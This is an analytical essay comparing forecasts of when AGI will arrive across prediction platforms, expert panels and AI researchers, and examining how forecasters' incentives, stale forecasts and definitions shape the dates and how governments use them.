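| Polymarket, reported in 2026 | AGI | 9% by 2027 | Traders | Their own digital dollars |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 | Invited experts | A fee, whatever they answer |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 | Superforecasters | A smaller fee and their reputation |
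| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Six researchers | Attention, influence and their reputation |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Six researchers | Attention, influence and their reputation |
| Company leaders, by April 2025 | AGI | By 2030 | Heads of three AI companies | Investment, staff and public trust |
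| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | An investor | Attention, and a public grade next year |

### How much of the difference comes from definitions?

The same people give very different dates for different milestones. Metaculus's two medians are 38 months apart, although both questions are on the same site and offer the same kind of reward. In one survey of a single panel, LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and AGI by 2050. That 20-year gap is almost as large as the 23-year range of all the dates in the table.

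Forecasts for a stricter milestone can be later than any date in the table. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of AI automating all human jobs by 2116.

The dates also summarise people's beliefs in different ways. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, 20% around 2035 and 25% around 2060. Their most likely year would be 2027, their median 2030 and their average 2037. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the most likely year for their scenario, Metaculus publishes a median and Manifold shows an average.

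LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. But the median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, so a typical expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%), in about 2057, which is the fairer date to compare with Metaculus's 2030.

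### Forecasts of the same milestone

LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks allows the cleanest comparison because three groups answered the same wording in the same three weeks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The size of the fee doesn't explain this order, since experts are paid the highest fee and gave the middle date.

Metaculus and Manifold reward people differently for forecasting the same event. In April 2026, Manifold's average was 2036. In June, the median on Metaculus was February 2033, with a 25% chance by March 2029 and a 75% chance by June 2041. The Metaculus forecast extends much further after its median than before it, so its average would also be later than 2033. The three-year gap between the platforms could come entirely from comparing an average with a median.

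Kalshi's 40% chance of OpenAI achieving AGI is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's forecast at the time. TechBullion reports that forecast as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which implies roughly 30% by 2030. OpenAI can't be more likely to achieve AGI than all developers together, so either Kalshi's traders were more optimistic than Metaculus's forecasters or they expected AGI to be judged by a looser standard.

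The widest disagreement is between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. The project forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, which is close in meaning to LEAP's AGI but demands more ability. A typical LEAP expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), while the project's researchers give top-expert-dominating AI at least a 35% chance before 2028. LEAP's AGI also requires a reasonable price and the agreement of other panellists, which might add a few years. The project also had newer evidence, but the gap predates it. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its researchers, gave top-expert-dominating AI a 23% chance by the end of 2027 in his previous forecast.

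The two groups disagree by more than a decade, and they have different rewards. But they also differ in background, methods and time spent on the question, so the comparison can't show that the rewards caused the disagreement.

### Do volunteers let their forecasts go stale?

Metaculus gives forecasters almost no reward for keeping a forecast of general AI up to date. The harder question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, and Metaculus averages scores over all 179 years. If a system passes the tests in 2030, only the first ten years will count, and Metaculus will fill in the rest with zeros. A revision that improves someone's score by 20 points for a year would therefore add only 20/179, or 0.11 points, to their final score, compared with 10 points on a two-year question. A spot score, which grades only the forecast in place at a set time, would reward updating even less.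 Metaculus set that time for the easier question at 20 January 2020, two days after it opened.

Metaculus knows that people neglect old forecasts. In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, it wrote that some forecasts "grow stale" and introduced a button for confirming them. It also lets people withdraw forecasts they don't want to keep updating, and its crowd forecast gives more weight to recent entries.

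This weighting doesn't simply cancel the effect of stale forecasts. Suppose that in 2026 nine people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2042, 2046 and 2056. Then news arrives that should halve everyone's expected wait, but only three people revise their forecasts. The last column counts each revised forecast three times, as a stand-in for Metaculus's weighting.

| Who revises | Median with equal weights | Median with revised forecasts counted three times |
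|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2036 | 2036 |
| The second, fifth and eighth | 2034 | 2032 |
| The three with the earliest dates | 2036 | 2029 |
| The three with the latest dates | 2034 | 2036 |
| Everyone | 2031 | 2031 |

When many members of a crowd have stopped updating their forecasts, the median can move too little or too much, depending on who comes back. If a representative third of the crowd revises, the unweighted median moves two years instead of five, and weighting recovers most of the difference. If only the most enthusiastic third returns, the unweighted median doesn't move, because those people were already on the early side of it, while the weighted median moves too far.

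The median forecast on the harder question has moved quickly at some times and slowly at others. Soon after the release of GPT-4, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median had moved earlier by 25 years in one year. The table gives later figures from Metaculus.

| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
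| A year before The Decoder's report | Mid-2057 | | |
| Soon after GPT-4 | October 2031 | | |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | About 1,900 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

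The median has moved earlier, later and earlier again. If stale forecasts were delaying the crowd's response to a run of good news, we would expect it to keep creeping in one direction as people gradually returned to update. It can also move fast. Most of the last change took about seven weeks, judging by the median of February 2033 that a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog recorded on 4 September 2026. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem that month. Fewer than 100 people can have joined the question between June and October, so many existing forecasters probably revised their forecasts, although Metaculus's weighting may instead have given a few active people a lot of influence.

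On the easier question, the crowd in late October 2026 still gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September, although the question remained open. This suggests that some forecasters had neglected to update. In June, the crowd had given a 25% chance to dates before 11 November. Forgotten forecasts don't move earlier, so some active forecasters must have added probability to the near future over the summer, perhaps because they thought an existing system would qualify.

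Metaculus forecasts on related questions don't fit together well. The median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median for general AI. In October 2025, the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and a system could perhaps be superintelligent without being able to build a model car, which the general AI question requires. But only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and Metaculus doesn't reward anyone for making the two forecasts consistent.

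Manifold's small market looks more clearly neglected. It had 23 traders in both December 2025 and April 2026, and its average forecast moved only from 2036.0 to 2036.4. Over roughly the same period, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

No published study appears to compare active and lapsed forecasters on these questions, though such a study should be easy to do. Metaculus's data service already lists the numbers of forecasters and forecasts on each question, which gives the average number of revisions per person. With the date of each person's last forecast, a researcher could also compare the median forecast of people who revised in the past three months with that of everyone else, before and after a major model release.

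### Copying, or reacting to the same news?

People who can see the crowd forecast may stay close to it, as experiments on other subjects have found. If this happens with AI timelines, individual forecasts on Metaculus should be closer together than those on LEAP, where panellists can't see one another's answers. At first sight they are. In June 2026, the middle half of Metaculus's forecast covered 12 years, from 2029 to 2041, while the middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast covered 26, from 2039 to 2065.

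But more distant dates tend to come with wider ranges. The later end of Metaculus's range is more than five times as far from 2026 as the earlier end, compared with three times for LEAP, so Metaculus's range is wider by this measure. Neither comparison is a good test, because if a thousand people copied one uncertain forecast, the combined range would be as wide as that forecast's. A proper test would measure the spread between individual forecasters' medians, but there seems to be no published study of that.

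Well-known forecasters also tend to revise their forecasts in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts with similar definitions of AGI. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date, while several others moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The post uses a loose standard for which definitions are similar, and notes that an aggregate can move simply because different people are forecasting.

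Such agreement exaggerates how much opinion has shifted, because people who haven't changed their minds have little reason to publish again. LEAP avoids this by asking its panellists the same question twice. In its first and eighth surveys, it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

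METR set off the next round of changes with a report in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest reason for their new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. If so, even people who follow AI closely may wait for a prominent event before revising their forecasts.

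In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are now updating too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while many sceptics expect the bottleneck to come later, when AI needs data from other fields. On that view, the report should bring forward the forecast date of a superhuman AI researcher but is weak evidence about when AI will surpass experts at everything. Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both give reasons unrelated to copying, and a shared reaction to the report would look the same as copying in a chart of dates.

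### Enthusiasts and cautious forecasters

A platform that relies on volunteers will attract people who find AI exciting, and they may expect milestones sooner. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was 17 years earlier than LEAP's for AGI in the spring and early summer of 2026, which fits this explanation. But the tests are different, and a system might pass Metaculus's list without being able to replace professionals in every office job.

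Epoch AI found that volunteers in the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. These views don't have to go together, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about real-world ability. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. To measure the effect of self-selection, a platform would have to ask volunteers and randomly invited people the same question, which nobody appears to have done for AGI.

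In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. They also raised their estimate of AI's impact by almost twice as much as experts did. If superforecasters were protecting their reputation for good judgement by avoiding dramatic forecasts that could look foolish, their dates should have been later than the experts'.

This is a change from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. The superforecasters may have since learned from being wrong. Both groups may still be making overly cautious forecasts to protect their reputations, because comparing them with each other can't reveal a habit they share. But LEAP publishes group medians, so a panellist who privately gives an unusual answer risks little embarrassment.

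### Attention, advocacy and investment

The AI Futures Project's researchers have a reason to publish early dates. In their November update, they call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, and a date in 2027 makes that call more urgent. But they may equally be calling for a pause because they believe the date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025, which was awkward because their scenario is called *AI 2027*, and moved them earlier again in 2026. These changes count against the idea that advocacy drives their forecasts, since we would then expect the dates to stay early whatever happened. They also have a reputation for accuracy to protect. By their own estimate, which Todd cites, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as their scenario.

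Anyone who remembered only the title of the scenario *AI 2027* would have come away with an earlier date than any author's median. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings.

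Modellers also have to choose their inputs, and their hopes and fears can influence those choices and so the forecast date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo changed two inputs. He shortened his estimate of how quickly the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4. He also lowered the task length at which he thought AI would fully automate coding, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. The table shows how each choice affects a simple projection that starts from AI's ability to complete 1.5-hour tasks in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

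| | AI must complete three-year tasks | AI must complete one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
| Ability doubles every 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

Together, the two choices bring the milestone two years closer. New measurements supported the faster doubling. The easier requirement rested on Kokotajlo's impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. (The project's own model gives earlier dates than this projection.)

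The November update shows how an AI company's incentives can affect someone else's forecast. Most of its methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods share much of their evidence, including METR's report on Anthropic, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The update acknowledges that such estimates may be too high. In its main model, acceleration as fast as METR's report implied had less than a 4% chance, so the modellers kept only the simulations that matched the report and got a median of February 2027. The modellers depend on what Anthropic tells them and METR, even if they have no wish to flatter the company.

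Company leaders have the clearest motive for optimism. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues for treating their statements as weak evidence for this reason, although Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. No one appears to have studied whether the leaders' predicted dates move earlier when their companies are raising money, which would be more informative. Data for such a study would be scarce, because, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) notes, most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and generally don't update the ones they make.

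Forecasters can get attention for a short, bold claim straight away, while a definition mainly gives critics a way to mark the claim wrong. Benaich's "AGI 2027" fits this pattern, and it is the only one of his nine predictions that Lee singles out for having no definition. Benaich does grade himself in public. He counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But because "AGI 2027" has no definition, he will have no conditions to check in 2027.

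### Rewards that arrive after AGI

Points and prizes may mean little to someone who expects AI to transform the economy before they can collect. This could bias their forecast as well as weaken their interest. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and thinks a prize would be worth half as much in a world with AGI. Under the formula for rewards that lose value after a catastrophe, their best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If they instead expect AGI to make money twice as useful, perhaps because they could invest it in a booming economy, their best report is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether they expect AGI to make money more or less useful.

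Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect money to become worthless. For five years after AGI, their median forecasts are world economic growth of 7.4% a year, a US employment rate of about 40% of the population, and a 1% chance that humans are extinct. Only 35 people forecast growth, and only 28 forecast employment.

No study appears to have asked forecasters how much they value a reward that comes after AGI. How much they value it probably has little effect on Metaculus forecasts, because the points at stake are already tiny. It could matter more for a large cash prize or a long-dated market contract, which would appeal least to people who expect AGI soon and think it will make money less useful. Those people can still gain attention and influence now by publishing an early date.

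## How do these forecasts reach policy, and how far can policy rely on them?

Forecasts of AI progress appear in several documents for governments, but there is little public evidence that they have changed a decision. A citation shows that someone found a forecast worth mentioning, but outsiders can rarely tell whether officials would have decided differently without it.

### Which forecasts governments read

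The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the clearest citations of these forecasts, using some from LEAP and some from a smaller pilot study. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

| Forecast cited | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance that AI scores 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | AI will keep getting better at solving problems |
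| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | AI will need a lot of energy |
| Few self-driving cars by 2030 | Businesses often adopt AI long after it becomes capable |
| AI packs six years of progress into two: 20% (AI forecasting experts) or 8% (superforecasters) | Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research |

Other evidence, such as trends in computing power, also supports the first three conclusions, so they would probably hold without the forecasts. AI exceeded the FrontierMath score forecast for 2030 within about seven months of the report's publication.

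PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the report's findings would inform discussions at an AI summit in India that month. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so decisions are hard to trace back to it.

British officials have used forecasts less directly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures that departments can test their policies against, but does not estimate how likely each one is. It cites no forecasting platform, expert panel or prediction market, and LEAP's forecasts reached it only through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which it does cite. It also directly cites a news story in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts that the company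 will have a real AI researcher by 2028.

Officials can also make a forecast without stating a probability. When the UK's health department adapted these scenarios, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the three in which progress continues or speeds up. That may be a sensible way to test a health service under pressure, but it leaves out futures in which the department spends heavily on AI and the technology disappoints.

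*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, uses Metaculus's crowd forecasts among other evidence. The researchers give specific dates their lowest rating, but they rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, markets and models all moved the same way. That agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, since forecasters often react to the same few reports. The researchers also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, although they used AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of the report.

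Citations of these forecasts are harder to find in legislative testimony and in AI companies' safety policies. The companies need the forecasts less because their policies mostly call for stronger protections once a model shows a dangerous ability, whenever that happens.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

Much of the money for forecasting research has come from donors in the effective altruism movement. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In February 2026, it announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It closed the fund on 30 March but still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

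In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that the movement should stop paying for forecasting, on which he estimated it had spent nearly $100 million. He wrote that donors to animal welfare can point to hens that no longer live in cages, and donors to malaria prevention to about 200,000 lives saved, but he could find no comparable case of a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. He also argued that if forecasts were very useful, more money would go to teams answering important questions and less to platforms and tools.

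Abramovitch was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and has made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets. He would gain status if people valued forecasting more, so he was arguing against his own interest in that respect, though he also wanted the money to go to other causes. He made at least one error, writing that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions in funding, and he accepted a correction when someone from the centre denied it.

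Josh Rosenberg heads the Forecasting Research Institute, and his salary depends on such funding. He replied that the institute had, for example, informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at US and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential, but Rosenberg says the institute has shown them to its funders, who judged the value of the work. Their review is some check on his claims, although they had already chosen to support the institute.

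The best public example is Coefficient Giving's grant programme for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg says Coefficient Giving told the institute that this played a role in its decision to fund the programme, and the programme's public description cites the tournament. Scores rose faster than the forecasters expected, but this error didn't undermine the decision, because faster progress made new benchmarks even more necessary.

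Rosenberg also argued that paid panels provide forecasts that markets don't. Officials often want to know how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, and there is no good way to ask this in a market. Markets also give traders little reason to work on distant or unlikely events, or to explain their reasoning. And a government report can more easily cite recognised experts than anonymous traders. The evidence on ten-year contracts supports much of what he said about markets, but it doesn't show that panels produce good forecasts on these questions. Rosenberg himself said the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream".

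Adam Siegel founded the forecasting software companies Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, which have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He said customers cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. For leaders, acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

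Siegel also said that selling forecasts to the US government is expensive because a supplier needs former senior officials to arrange meetings with the people who control budgets. Even after an agency agrees to buy, contracting can take months or be impossible. An $8 million grant therefore pays for less than it seems to. Siegel wants funders to spend less on accuracy and more on getting leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will change their decision. His company now sells forecasts as part of broader analysis, so it could benefit from that change. Customers may also have given him polite reasons for leaving rather than the real ones.

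Others who work in forecasting doubted that more precision would help. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has funded several forecasting projects, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. In this view, forecasting helps mainly by making people write clear questions and state where they disagree.

Nobody in the dispute could publicly show how often forecasts improve decisions. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. If some officials receive a forecast and similar officials don't, a difference in their decisions would be much better evidence of the forecast's effect than a list of citations or private meetings.

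### How wrong can a forecast be before the decision changes?

Imagine a government that can spend £120 million on preparing for a sudden acceleration in AI research. If the acceleration comes, the preparation saves £1 billion. If it doesn't, the money is wasted. For a probability p,

Expected net benefit = p × £1,000 million − £120 million

The spending is worthwhile only if p is above 12%. In the pilot study, one group of forecasters put p above that threshold and the other put it below.

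| Whose forecast the government uses | Probability | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | −£40 million |
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | +£80 million |

A much smaller difference can also reverse the decision. If the true probability is 10%, the government should expect to lose £20 million by going ahead, but a forecast of 14% would lead it to expect a gain of £20 million. An error of this size is realistic, since events that happen 10% of the time receive average forecasts of 14% to 15% in Hoga and Lehmann's model of Metaculus forecasts.

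The mistake costs £20 million on average, or a sixth of the programme's price. A small forecasting error is most likely to change the decision when the true probability is close to the threshold, but the wrong choice also costs least there, relative to the sums at stake. An official can work out the threshold before asking for a forecast. An error of four points doesn't matter if the forecast is 60%, but if it is 14%, the official should find out more about who produced it.

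Many policies don't need a precise probability. The RAND researchers recommend basing safety rules on abilities AI has already shown, and supporting research and training regardless of forecast dates. The government can base help for workers on observed job losses, though it has to build the system for delivering that help before the losses occur.

A forecast can also help a government choose what to wait for before acting. In the pilot study, forecasters' probability of a sudden acceleration rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That is above the 12% threshold, so a government that believed the superforecasters' 8% could plan to start spending once AI outperformed researchers on such projects. But the acceleration might then come before the government was prepared.

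### When moving the number becomes the reward

When a forecast can affect regulation or funding, people with a stake in the result have a reason to try to change the forecast. A company that wants to release a model gains from a low forecast of the model's dangers, while a campaigner for stricter rules gains from a high one. According to a commenter on Abramovitch's post, AI companies pay the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts to use in their safety planning. The commenter took this as evidence that the forecasts are useful, but it would also mean that some of the institute's customers have a stake in what it forecasts.

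A simple model shows when influence matters more than an accuracy prize. Let q be what a forecaster believes, and let B be today's value of a prize that pays B × (1 − Brier score). Let V be what it would be worth to the forecaster to raise the published probability from 0% to 100%. If the published number is an average of n forecasts, then

Best report = q + V / (2 × n × B)

The table uses a V of $200. It compares a $100 prize paid to the forecaster immediately with the same prize paid in fourteen years, which is worth about $12 today.

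| Forecasters in the average | Exaggeration with an immediate prize | Exaggeration with a prize in fourteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 points | 17 points |
| 5 | 20 points | As far as the platform allows |

Forecasters can influence policy as soon as their forecasts are published, but they can win a prize for accuracy only after the question resolves. Long-range forecasts from small groups are therefore the most vulnerable to exaggeration by forecasters who want to influence policy. If forecasters want different policies, their exaggerations may cancel out, but if most want the same policy, adding more forecasters doesn't remove the bias.

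Medians offer less protection against misreporting in a small group. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), came from a workshop in which an average of only five or six people answered each question. FLI campaigns for stronger controls on AI. If five people believe 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the median is 20%. The person who believes 20% can double the median by reporting 40%. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

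Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone distorted an AI forecast to change a policy. Such a case would be hard to detect, because a strategic forecast can be the same number as a sincere one. Forecasters also have a reason not to distort their forecasts, since they have reputations to protect. But when officials rarely act on forecasts, people gain little by distorting them, so good behaviour so far doesn't show what people will do once officials rely on forecasts more.

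### Warnings that make themselves false

A forecast can change the event it describes. The RAND researchers give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies planned around it because they expected their rivals to keep up, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon could similarly attract investors and researchers who then speed up progress.

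A warning can have the opposite effect. Imagine that a major AI-enabled cyberattack has a 30% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it strengthens its defences. The government will act if the published forecast is above 20%.

| Published forecast | Does the government act? | Actual chance of an attack | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 30% | 0.273 |
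| 20% | No | 30% | 0.220 |
| 21% | Yes | 5% | 0.073 |
| 30% | Yes | 5% | 0.110 |

No published forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the probability. A forecast of 30% makes the government act, which lowers the chance to 5%, while a forecast of 5% leaves it at 30%. A forecaster gets the best score by reporting 21%, which is just high enough to make the government act but matches neither probability. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but only because a forecaster's report doesn't usually affect the outcome.

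In this case the forecaster's incentive happens to be good for the public. But forecasters can improve their scores by making an outcome more predictable, even if they also make it worse. If the government's response would instead make an attack 99% certain, a forecaster could get an even better score by provoking that response and forecasting 99%.

The natural solution is to ask for a forecast for each choice. Here the honest answers are 30% without stronger defences and 5% with them, so the government can see that stronger defences would cut the risk by 25 percentage points. Rosenberg and the RAND researchers both favour such conditional forecasts.

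When forecasters estimate the chance of an attack with and without stronger defences, only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the government strengthens its defences, nobody will learn how likely an attack was without them. A forecaster who believes that chance is 30% but wants the government to act could therefore report 60%, without hurting their score if the government does act. If the government decided at random in some cases whether to act, both kinds of forecast could be scored. That could work for a small pilot programme, but hardly for national defences.

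Some forecasters avoid the problem by assuming that a particular policy won't happen. The Government Office for Science leaves any response by the British government out of its scenarios, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The AI Futures Project assumes, when it forecasts dates for powerful AI, that nobody slows AI development by much. If governments heed its call for a slowdown and those dates pass without powerful AI, that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

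### What an official should ask

Five questions can help an official decide how much weight to give an AI forecast. The table applies them to three forecasts from sources used in the official documents above.

| | LEAP: 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | Metaculus: general AI in November 2030 | Sam Altman: an AI researcher at OpenAI by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered? | Experts who accepted an invitation | About 1,900 volunteers | The head of the company building it |
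| What did they gain? | $166.67 per survey, and possibly an accuracy prize | A few points | Investment, staff and attention |
| When did they last update? | 2025 | At different times, some perhaps years ago | 2025 |
| How will it be scored? | Against the benchmark result | By an average that runs until 2199 | No formal score |
| How did the same group do before? | Experts in the institute's 2022 tournament expected too little progress on benchmarks | Among the best in one AI contest, too low on benchmarks in another | One grader marked his prediction about AI agents in 2025 as wrong |

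The official should also read the original question rather than a summary. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of a question about rapid AI progress in *Introducing LEAP*. In 2026, Good Judgment complained that another of the institute's summaries made superforecasters sound more confident about AI forecasting systems than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but an official can check the complaint by comparing the summary with the report.

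A recent update matters most when AI is changing quickly. But a panel with an outdated FrontierMath forecast may still be useful on other subjects, so the official could ask it for new answers before discarding its views on jobs or electricity.

The track record should cover the same subject and a similar time horizon. For example, the overall accuracy scores from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament don't show the superforecasters' larger errors on AI.
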